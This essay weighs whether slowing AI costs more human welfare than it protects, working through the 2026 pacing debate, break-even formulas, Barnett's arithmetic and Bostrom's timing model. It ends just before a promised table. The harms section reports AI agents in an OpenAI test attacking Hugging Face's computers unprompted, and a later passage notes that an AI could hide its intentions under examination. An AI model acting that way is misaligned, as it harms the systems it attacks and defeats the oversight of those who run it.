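# Does slowing AI cost more human welfare than it protects?

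## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Governments and companies can delay artificial intelligence by regulating its uses, holding back finished models or limiting how fast new ones improve. People disagree about whether such a slowdown does more to harm human welfare than to protect it. One camp thinks the greater danger is under-provision, meaning that people get less AI than would be best for them overall, or get it later, and so go without cures, growth and safer technology. The other camp answers that AI could do far more harm than any delay if people misuse it or its makers lose control of it.

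In 2026 some of the most prominent calls for a slowdown came from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the day) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In this debate, pacing means limiting how fast frontier models improve without stopping their improvement. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities. TechRadar reported in *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had joined the call.

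Much of the opposition was about rivalry between states. President Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. The chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report that Slashdot relayed in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Kumar (2026) opposed a slowdown in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in Time.

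Other critics argue that a slowdown would lead to deaths. Stinson (2026), in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching...*, warns that slowing medical AI puts patients at risk. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI to go faster because it could benefit billions of people alive today, above all through quicker medical progress and greater prosperity. The argument predates the current calls for pacing. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". A somewhat impatient Fortune article (2023) quoted both lines.

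### Opportunity cost

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If a hospital spends its spare budget on a scanner, the opportunity cost is the nurses it could have hired instead. The opportunity cost of slowing a technology is forgone welfare, which means the health, income and years of life people would have had if the technology had arrived sooner.

Deaths caused by delay are hard to see. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, there is a victim, a culprit and probably a log of the conversation. When someone dies of a disease two years before the cure, the death certificate lists the disease, and no one has reason to add the regulation or pause that delayed the cure. People can count such deaths only once the cure exists, and if it never comes, they have no date to count from. Amodei, who wants to slow down, gives one of the visible cases.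 His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, though this doesn't show that anyone's caution delayed the cure.

Officials hear from people injured by a harmful product they approved, but rarely from people whom a delayed product would have saved. They may therefore underestimate the harm caused by delay, although this doesn't show by how much. They may also underestimate the benefits of prevention, because nobody can name the people who would have died in a pandemic that never started.

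Andreessen's word "murder" adds a claim about blame. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and on that view a regulator who delays a cure does something less bad than a poisoner does. In a comparison of welfare, a death from the delay and a death from the poison count equally, regardless of blame.

### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing AI" can refer to several policies, and each gives up different benefits. Even supporters use the word "pacing" loosely. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, begins its examination of the employees' statement by asking what the word means, and warns that slowing progress could mean going without new cures.

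Rules on particular uses govern what people may do with AI in one field, as when a medical regulator requires approval for diagnostic software. The loss falls within that field and begins at once, because the tool already exists and patients could be benefiting from it. Meanwhile, the underlying models keep improving. Stinson's complaint about healthcare is mainly about this kind of rule.

A delayed release keeps a finished model from the public for some weeks or months, usually so that the developer can test it or add safeguards. Users then get the whole model. The developer can use it in-house in the meantime, including to build the next one, so delaying releases does little by itself to slow the growth of capabilities.

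Limits on frontier training delay models more capable than today's. Hospitals, firms and laboratories keep the models they have and can go on finding new uses for them, so people go without only what the later models alone could have done. That loss is large if curing the major diseases takes far more capable AI, and much smaller if the main delay is in running clinical trials or getting doctors to adopt existing tools. Amodei's version of pacing is a limit of this kind, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

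A general pause stops all training or deployment of more capable models for a period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A pause gives up even the gradual gains that a training limit would allow, and its length can't be known in advance if it depends on a treaty.

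Critics and defenders of a slowdown often have different policies in mind. Fortune's reviewer answered Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That is a fair reply to the charge that safety advocates want to keep AI out of hospitals, but a weaker defence of training limits, because medicine uses the same general-purpose models that other fields do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and anyone who agrees but wants to slow frontier development has to account for some of those cures coming later.

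### Three kinds of harm

The harms that a slowdown might prevent also differ, in size and in what it takes to prevent them.

Everyday misuse is the deliberate use of AI for familiar wrongs such as fraud, harassment and routine cybercrime. Cases are frequent, each hurts a limited number of people, and investigators can in principle count them. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause vast damage, for instance by building a pathogen that starts a pandemic. It may never happen, so estimates of the risk rest on judgments about who would try and how much AI would help them.

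Loss of control means harm by AI systems acting against the intentions of those who built or run them. In a small example from 2026, a swarm of AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage. The worst outcome people fear from loss of control is human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance" that everyone could die in the immediate future.

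Misuse and loss of control also need different remedies. In his second essay, Amodei attributes misuse to the safeguards developers put on a model and how well they test them. He attributes loss of control to how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Rules on particular uses may therefore help against fraud but do almost nothing about a system that escapes its developer during training. Extra time before the next generation of models could help with loss of control if researchers use it well, but it would leave fraudsters with the models they already have.

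### Whose welfare, and in what units

Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two moral views in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of all possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. A hundred-year delay that made human extinction slightly less likely would be terrible on the person-affecting view, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended, but it could be excellent on the impersonal view, because of all the generations who might live afterwards.

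Either view needs a way to measure welfare, and the simplest is to count deaths. Health economists often prefer the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life weighted by how healthy or good it is. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years at a weight of 0.7 yields seven QALYs. Unlike a count of deaths, a count of QALYs distinguishes saving a child from saving a ninety-year-old, and it includes the benefit of relieving an illness that does not kill.

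To compare lives with economic growth, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by one in 100,000, the value of a statistical life among them is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not how much money any of them would accept to die.

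### The break-even formula

Suppose that a slowdown delays AI's benefits by *D* years and lowers the chance of human extinction by Δ*p*. Let *N* be the world's population, *M* the number of people who die each year, and *a* the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. On average the slowdown then saves Δ*p* × *N* people from extinction, and *D* × *a* × *M* people die who would have lived. It saves existing lives on balance if

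Δ*p* × *N* > *D* × *a* × *M*

Dividing both sides by *N* gives *D* × *a* × *M*/*N*, the break-even risk reduction. This is how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to make up for the deaths AI would have prevented in that time. With about 62 million deaths a year and 8.2 billion people, *M*/*N* is roughly 0.0076. If AI would have prevented every death (*a* = 1), each year of delay must lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. If AI would have prevented one death in ten, each year must lower it by about 0.076 points.

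| Length of delay | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.38 points | 0.038 points | 0.0038 points |
| 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.076 points | 0.0076 points |
| 5 years | 3.8 points | 0.38 points | 0.038 points |
| 10 years | 7.6 points | 0.76 points | 0.076 points |

These are percentage points of absolute risk, so a fall from 10% to 9.24% is just enough to justify a one-year delay at *a* = 1. A delay cannot lower the risk by more than the starting risk, so someone who puts the danger of extinction at 1% could not justify waiting longer than about sixteen months at *a* = 1, or about thirteen years at *a* = 0.1.

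*D* is the delay to the benefits, which may be shorter than the delay to the models if hospitals are still adopting the AI they have. The quantity *a* is the share of deaths that AI would prevent once it is in full use, because a delay pushes the whole schedule back. If the share of deaths AI prevents would rise from zero to a tenth over twenty years, starting a year later would lose, over the whole period, as many prevented deaths as one year at the full tenth, even though hardly any of those deaths would fall in the first year. A limit on training leaves existing models in use, so under that policy *a* includes only the deaths that later models would have prevented.

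The population figures are close to current data. *M*/*N* is the world's crude death rate, or the average person's mortality hazard (the chance of dying in a given year). *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on United Nations figures, lists 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or 0.77 percentage points. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which also uses UN projections, lists 62.39 million deaths for 2024 and 63.14 million for 2025, and its 2026 edition lists 63.63 million for 2026. The round figure of 62 million is therefore about two years old. Population has also grown, reaching 8.30 billion in July 2026 according to StatisticsTimes' *World population*, so the break-even point barely changes. The projections come from the UN's 2024 revision, whose findings the UN Population Division still featured on its website in 2026.

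The formula omits many factors, and they don't all change the result in the same direction. It counts deaths rather than years of life lost. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live, but many of those who die in a given year are old, and curing what killed them might give them perhaps ten more. On those numbers, a death by extinction takes away four times as many years, and the requirement at *a* = 1 drops from 0.76 points to 0.19. If AI could also reverse ageing, an eighty-year-old would gain as much as a child, and this adjustment would disappear.

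Counting quality of life has the opposite effect, since everyone who lives through a delay goes without the better health and higher income that AI would have brought. If future people count at all, they far outweigh both corrections. Barnett, who rejects the argument, cites 10<sup>23</sup> as the number of future lives that a permanent catastrophe could rule out. With that number in place of *N*, the reduction in risk needed to offset the harm of a year's delay at *a* = 1 is less than one part in a quadrillion.

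The formula also omits disasters short of extinction, but they are easy to add. Suppose that a slowdown lowers by one percentage point the chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 300 million people. That saves three million lives on average, which is about how many people die worldwide from all causes in eighteen days. It would therefore justify a delay of about eighteen days at *a* = 1, or nearly six months at *a* = 0.1.

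## The case that too little AI is the greater danger

People who think under-provision is the greater danger reason roughly like this:

1. Disease, ageing and poverty already cause enormous suffering, and they will certainly cause more next year.
2. AI can reduce that suffering by speeding up medicine, research and economic growth.
3. Restrictions on AI postpone the relief, so some people die or stay poor who would have been saved.
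4. Existing law can punish most misuse, and defenders can use AI as well as attackers can.
5. Too little AI is therefore likely to cost more welfare than misuse does.

Marc Andreessen (2023) made most of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, four months before his remark about murder. He observes that more intelligent people tend to be healthier and richer and to live longer. AI would give everyone more intelligence to draw on, so he expects a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and eventually cures for all diseases. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen accepts AI will make some crimes easier and proposes using AI for defence.

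Andreessen's later essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), suggests a reason to expect too little AI even without regulation. It cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that holds for AI, developers have too little incentive to build it, because the other 98% goes to others. But a company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could pay for only a small fraction of the damage, so developers also have too little incentive to be careful.

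The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's first essay, objects that it lists the good things people have done with intelligence and leaves out the bad ones. If AI amplifies what people can do, it also amplifies what poisoners and warring states can do. The fourth step is meant to address this, but it covers only misuse. Andreessen addresses loss of control separately. He argues that the idea that AI might decide to kill people is a category error, because AI is not alive and has no goals. That reply looks weaker since the attack on Hugging Face, because the damage was the same whether or not the agents wanted anything.

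### Over-regulation of ordinary uses

The argument has a modest form and a strong form. The modest form is about rules on everyday uses of AI in fields such as medicine, hiring and finance. In *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, for example, the International Center for Law & Economics says it wants governments to rely on the laws, agencies and courts they already have. A criminal who uses ChatGPT to commit fraud has still committed fraud, and a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by race should still face legal action. The centre also warns that heavy rules would hold back tools that could combat misuse, and would protect large AI firms from new competitors.

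Punishment after the event works reasonably well when there is a culprit who can pay or go to prison. It works badly for catastrophic misuse, because no court could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. The modest form of the argument is therefore strongest for frequent, limited harms.

Jason Riley, a Wall Street Journal columnist, supports a similar policy because he expects little from AI. He points out in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies* that AI hasn't cured cancer or doubled the human lifespan, and argues that it doesn't justify draconian rules. He cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 1% to the global economy over a decade. Riley's view of what the models can do quickly became outdated. It also fits poorly with the strong form, because if AI's benefits are that small, people lose little by waiting for them.

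AI4People, an ethical framework published in 2018 by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, warns that a society that fears or misunderstands AI may use less of it than it should and forgo the benefits. It calls this "underuse" and treats it as a danger alongside overuse and misuse, but does not argue that underuse is the greater danger.

This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 2,000 lives a year and an approval rule delays it by one year. The rule has almost no effect on extinction risk, so it is justified only if it prevents about 2,000 deaths from faulty diagnoses, or harms of similar weight. Someone could conclude that the rule is a mistake and still want a treaty banning superintelligence.

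A person can also hold the strong form without the modest one. Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long pause, said in 2023 that he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems. The law-and-economics writers would probably find both too burdensome.

### Delayed superintelligence

The strong form of the argument concerns the most capable future systems and describes much larger losses. Barnett argues that once AI can replace human labour, it will come to drive most innovation and most improvement in living standards, so stopping it would stop nearly all technological progress. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the technologies that later ran on it.

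One critic replied that existing models have much of this potential. If AI capabilities stopped improving at their 2027 level, the critic said, economic growth would still rise well above 5% a year as firms adapted the models to robotics and other work. Barnett doubted this because many pause proposals limit the supply of AI chips, which developers also need to train robots. The benefits lost to a slowdown therefore depend partly on how governments enforce it, because a cap on the largest training runs would restrict robotics less than a general shortage of chips.

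Andreessen also says, at the end of his first essay, that the greatest risk of all is China winning global dominance in AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). On that view, a slowdown in the West alone would be especially bad, because the West would go without AI's benefits while a rival kept developing the dangerous systems.

Some of these proponents would profit from faster AI. Andreessen is a co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. Mechanize also sponsored *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post that opposes pausing now, though Decker promises that his views are independent of the sponsorship. Andreessen thinks some executives on the other side support regulation because it would shut out their competitors. He calls them "bootleggers", after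 the smugglers who profited from Prohibition.

### Barnett's arithmetic

In a reply to someone who thought that slowing AI would save lives, Barnett assumed for the sake of argument that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was 2% and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then lower the risk by one percentage point.

Barnett compared that with the deaths during the pause. About 63 million people die each year, and he expected this to rise to about 74 million by 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. For the average person, a 1% chance of death from AI is much lower than an 8.3% chance of death from ageing and disease. Barnett added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk from AI would raise the average person's overall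 chance of death, because about 136 million people, or 1.7%, would die while waiting.

The break-even formula gives the same results. With *D* = 10, *a* = 1, *M* = 68 million and *N* = 8.2 billion, the break-even risk reduction is 8.3 percentage points. The earlier ten-year figure was 7.6 points only because it was based on 62 million deaths a year.

The weak point is *a*, the share of deaths that AI would have prevented. Barnett sets it at 1, meaning AI cures everything, including old age, and prevents every accident and killing. The table keeps his other assumptions and shows how large *a* must be before the delay loses more lives than it saves. The five-year row applies the same assumptions to a pause of intermediate length.

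| Length of pause | Fall in risk | Break-even at *a* = 1 | Delay loses more lives if *a* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 point | 1.7 points | 60% |
| 5 years | 1 point | 4.1 points | 24% |
| 10 years | 1 point | 8.3 points | 12% |

The case against a ten-year pause is fairly strong on these numbers, since AI would need to prevent only about one death in eight, but the case against a two-year pause holds only if AI comes close to curing ageing. Barnett expects AI to extend lifespans greatly, and he relies on this when he treats deaths from old age as comparable to deaths in war. Without such long lifespans, counting years of life instead of deaths would weaken his case.

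Elsewhere he says that a ten-year setback to medicine could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people, nearly 50% more than his own count of 680 million. Reaching a billion would require either 100 million deaths a year or a delay of almost fifteen years.

The critic agreed that pausing is bad on utilitarian grounds if future lives count for nothing and a pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But the critic expected a notably larger reduction, and suspected there were ways to get many of the benefits of a pause while still allowing much better biotechnology research.

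The critic, who was in their mid-twenties, also thought that waiting was in their own interest because they were unlikely to die soon. Barnett answered that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, which is comparable to his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him in the next twenty years. The critic then put their own chance of dying over that period at 1.5 to 3%, including only 0.5 to 1 percentage point from chronic illness, where AI would help most. Young people therefore have less to gain from earlier cures than their overall death rate suggests, unless they also count the benefits to their parents and grandparents, as Barnett urged.

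All these calculations leave out future generations. Barnett rejects the argument that their welfare should decide the matter. He says it assumes that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, that people alive today can be replaced without moral loss, that delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation is, and that welfare in the distant future counts as much as welfare now. He finds none of these assumptions overwhelmingly compelling, and he also thinks AI successors could carry on much of what matters. In his timing model, Bostrom considers only what is best for people already alive.

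### A shorter, well-timed pause

In a later exchange, another critic accepted that people would die because of a delay, but thought Barnett seemed to be imagining a pause of several decades that would reduce risk only slightly. The critic thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less, devoted to safety, was feasible and could easily halve the risk by massively increasing the total amount of safety work.

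If AI could prevent every death (*a* = 1), a five-year pause must lower the risk by 3.8 percentage points to break even, so a pause that halves the risk breaks even if the risk starts at 7.6%. At *a* = 0.1, it breaks even if the risk starts at 0.76%. Barnett's own estimate of the risk, about 4%, falls between the two. On that estimate, halving the risk would justify a pause of a little over two and a half years even at *a* = 1.

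Barnett replied that no pause would come close to halving the risk. He doubted that even a long, well-timed pause would lower it by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this. He also argued that more time would not necessarily lead to better AI, since developers could use it to entrench their own biases. His conclusion therefore depends on a factual claim about how much a pause would lower the risk, which is an assumption in the arithmetic.

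The two also disagreed about how much existential risk is worth accepting to avoid a year's delay. The critic suggested 0.1 percentage points, partly because a war or pandemic during the delay could leave worse people in charge of AI. Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 percentage point. As evidence, he said that societies spend enormous sums on healthcare and very little on preventing extinction. The critic replied that they spend even less on research explicitly aimed at ageing. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine and public health, including campaigns against smoking, slows the damage of ageing, though it isn't described that way. The critic partly agreed.

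Another participant asked whether a pause might be worthwhile even if it only postponed extinction, since everyone would get a few more years. Barnett agreed that this would be true of an asteroid, which brings no benefits, but said that delaying AI would also delay its cures. The participant thought the answer depended on how high the risk was. If powerful AI could be expected to kill 70% of people no matter when it was built, someone who cared only about those now alive should delay it indefinitely. The break-even formula leaves this out because it includes only the reduction in risk, not the years people live before a disaster.

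### Whether a pause would end

Critics of a pause also worry that it would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress is driven by steadily improving computer chips and rapidly growing spending. The spending depends on investors' confidence, which would be hard to restore once a pause broke the momentum. In this account, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress that only better chips would end. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone alive would die of something else.

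Barnett described a legal route to the same result in 2023. A pause that governments ended only when developers could prove their systems safe might last for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Computing power would accumulate in the meantime, so lifting the pause would risk a sudden jump in capabilities, which would give officials another reason to extend it. He mentioned Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a permanent phase-out. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

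Even a small chance that a pause lasts much longer than planned raises the risk reduction needed to justify it. Suppose a planned two-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting fifty years, and the extra years bring no further safety. The expected delay is then 4.4 years instead of two, and the break-even risk reduction at *a* = 1 rises from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

But Barnett also argues that a long pause would be very hard to maintain. The price of computing has historically halved every two or three years, and better algorithms cut the cost of training further. He thinks that holding back AI for more than a few decades might take a global police state, with a loss of liberty that a count of deaths doesn't include. If he is right about prices, the same computing power would cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much after ten years. Investors could then restart frontier training for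 far less money, so a permanent winter is less plausible, and a lasting pause would need governments determined to maintain it.

Some supporters of a pause hope for a very long one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades, giving people time to either solve the safety problem or fortify the pause so it could last indefinitely. Decker thinks that calling for a pause until researchers solve alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) amounts to calling for a permanent stop, because nobody could ever be certain they had solved it. But he also observes that people never prove they understand each other's words, and get by with communication that is "solved enough". Governments could apply the same standard to alignment when deciding whether to end a pause.

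KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would fail to restart for an extremely long time after a pause, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of letting dangerous AI go ahead. Her first point is a good answer to fears about investors, who come back when there is money to make. It is a weaker answer to Barnett's worry about regulators, who can know how valuable a technology is and still be afraid to allow it.

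### Causing a death and delaying a cure

Someone could accept all the numbers and still hold that killing is worse than failing to save. If an AI kills a healthy woman, its developers have taken years she would otherwise have had. A patient whose cure comes too late dies of the disease, and it isn't obvious that the patient was entitled to have everyone else risk extinction for an earlier cure.

Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that the difference between harming patients and failing to help them doesn't matter, because the patient dies either way. They can also argue that a slowdown does harm people. A company that decides not to build a model is withholding help, but a government that forbids a willing company to build it is more like someone who stops a passer-by from throwing a rope to a drowning man. Most people would say that person had harmed the drowning man. The comparison is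 less persuasive if pulling on the rope might capsize a boat full of other people, and supporters of a slowdown believe frontier AI carries that kind of risk.

The formula can include this disagreement as a weight on deaths caused by AI. If such a death counts twice as much as one from a disease that AI would have cured, a delay has to reduce risk by only half as much to break even. Barnett's ten-year pause would have to reduce risk by 8.3 points but reduces it by one, so the objection overturns his conclusion only for people who think that causing a death is more than about eight times as bad as allowing one by delaying a cure. A weight of two is enough to justify his two-year pause, which would have to reduce risk by 1.7 points.

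## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Barnett compared pauses of a fixed length with no pause, while Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on timing, asks how long a delay would be best for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will otherwise do so before long, and success would bring many more years in better health. Waiting can still make sense if a more skilful surgeon might become available. Bostrom objects to other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because anyone who refuses to play that game is safe.

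The analogy is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who want a global ban and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He gives the average person 40 remaining years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007).

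If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

It is easier to show that launching superintelligence eventually is better than never launching it than to determine when the risk has fallen far enough. By Bostrom's account, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

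### How long to wait

In the timing model, people face a mortality hazard of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 (2.5%) a year until the launch. If the launch succeeds, the hazard drops to *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 a year. If it fails, everyone dies.

The chance of failure falls as safety research advances. It starts at *p*<sub>0</sub>, and each year of research removes a fraction *g* of whatever risk remains. With *g* = 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. For a launch at time *t*, the risk is

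*p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

A person's expected remaining years are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that makes the total largest is

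*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If this comes out at zero or less, the best time is now.

The formula is easier to understand as a rule for when to stop waiting. A little more delay is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

The left side is the speed at which the risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which people die who would have lived through a successful launch, minus a small allowance for the time people enjoy while they wait. The time to launch is when the two sides are equal, which happens when the risk falls to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

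With *g* = 10%, the stopping point is a risk of 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years. With *g* = 50%, the stopping point falls to 3.4%, but a risk that starts at 50% reaches it in only 3.9 years. The table applies the formula to a wider range of values.

| Risk at the start | *g* = 1% | *g* = 10% | *g* = 50% | *g* = 90% |
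|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, as the 50% row shows. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting barely reduces the danger while people continue to die. If it removes 90% each year, most of the danger is gone within two years. Long waits are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If the risk starts above 97% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

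The exact dates matter less than the pattern. With a starting risk of 20% and *g* = 10%, waiting the ideal eight months instead of launching immediately adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The next table applies his formulas to the same three cases, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

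| Version of the model | 20% risk, *g* = 10% | 50% risk, *g* = 10% | 50% risk, *g* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 1 year | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further in the future it is. It reduces the value of living for centuries much more than the value of the next few decades, so people have less reason to risk those decades on an early launch.

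Better lives after the launch favour launching sooner, because each year of waiting is then a year of worse life. If the gap in quality is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life soon. But there is a limit to how much quality can shorten the wait, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With a 50% risk and *g* = 10%, they should still wait about 3.6 years even for an infinitely good life.

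The last row accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they don't value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Drawing on studies in health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling a lifespan raises its value by only about 67%. This assumption lengthens the waits, but none becomes very long.

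### Pausing at the last stage

In the basic model, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it more likely that progress will be moderate until a system is ready to launch, because researchers cannot study that system before they have it. Once they do, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, which slows as they solve the easier problems.

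In Bostrom's scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months after the system is ready, then 25% a year for about a year, then 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% a year from then on. This favours a short pause because the remaining risk must be higher to justify waiting as progress slows. Under the basic model's stopping rule, waiting is worthwhile at the 70% rate only if the risk is above 2%. That threshold rises to about 8% at the 25% rate, 32% at the 5% rate, and 54% at the 2% rate.

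If the fastest period lasts three months and the next lasts a year, a risk of 20% falls to about 11%, and a risk of 50% falls to about 28%. In both cases the best pause lasts fifteen months.

It can even be worth hurrying to reach the stage where research is so productive. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system would by default be ready in five years, but at some levels of risk, the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

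Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. He gives equal odds to seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and assumes that a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing disaster. The average risk before any test is 50%. Passing the first test would lower it to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. People should then choose a rule instead of a date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if those in charge are willing to act on a failed test. For most starting levels of risk, the rule leads to a launch within a year or two.

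Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until a system is ready and then being prepared to pause briefly before launching it fully. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. He estimates that current leads are a few months long, so the pause would also be short.

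### The death rate in the model

The model has far too many people dying in the early years. It sets the risk of death at 2.5% a year, more than three times the real death rate of about 0.75%. Bostrom chose 2.5% because a constant risk at that level gives people 40 more years on average. The model applies this rate from the start, although real people mostly die towards the end of those 40 years. As a result, 22% of people now alive die in the model's first ten years, compared with about 8% on Barnett's figures for annual deaths.

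This makes waiting look too harmful. Putting *m*<sub>0</sub> = 0.0075 into the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years. But that is too long, because a constant hazard of 0.75% would mean people live another 133 years on average. The hazard of a fixed group rises as its members age, and no newborns join to bring it down.

A fairer version starts the hazard at 0.75% and raises it by 0.063 percentage points each year, which again gives people 40 more years on average. The same stopping rule applies, with the current hazard in place of *m*<sub>0</sub>. The last two columns of this table are a recalculation and do not come from Bostrom's paper.

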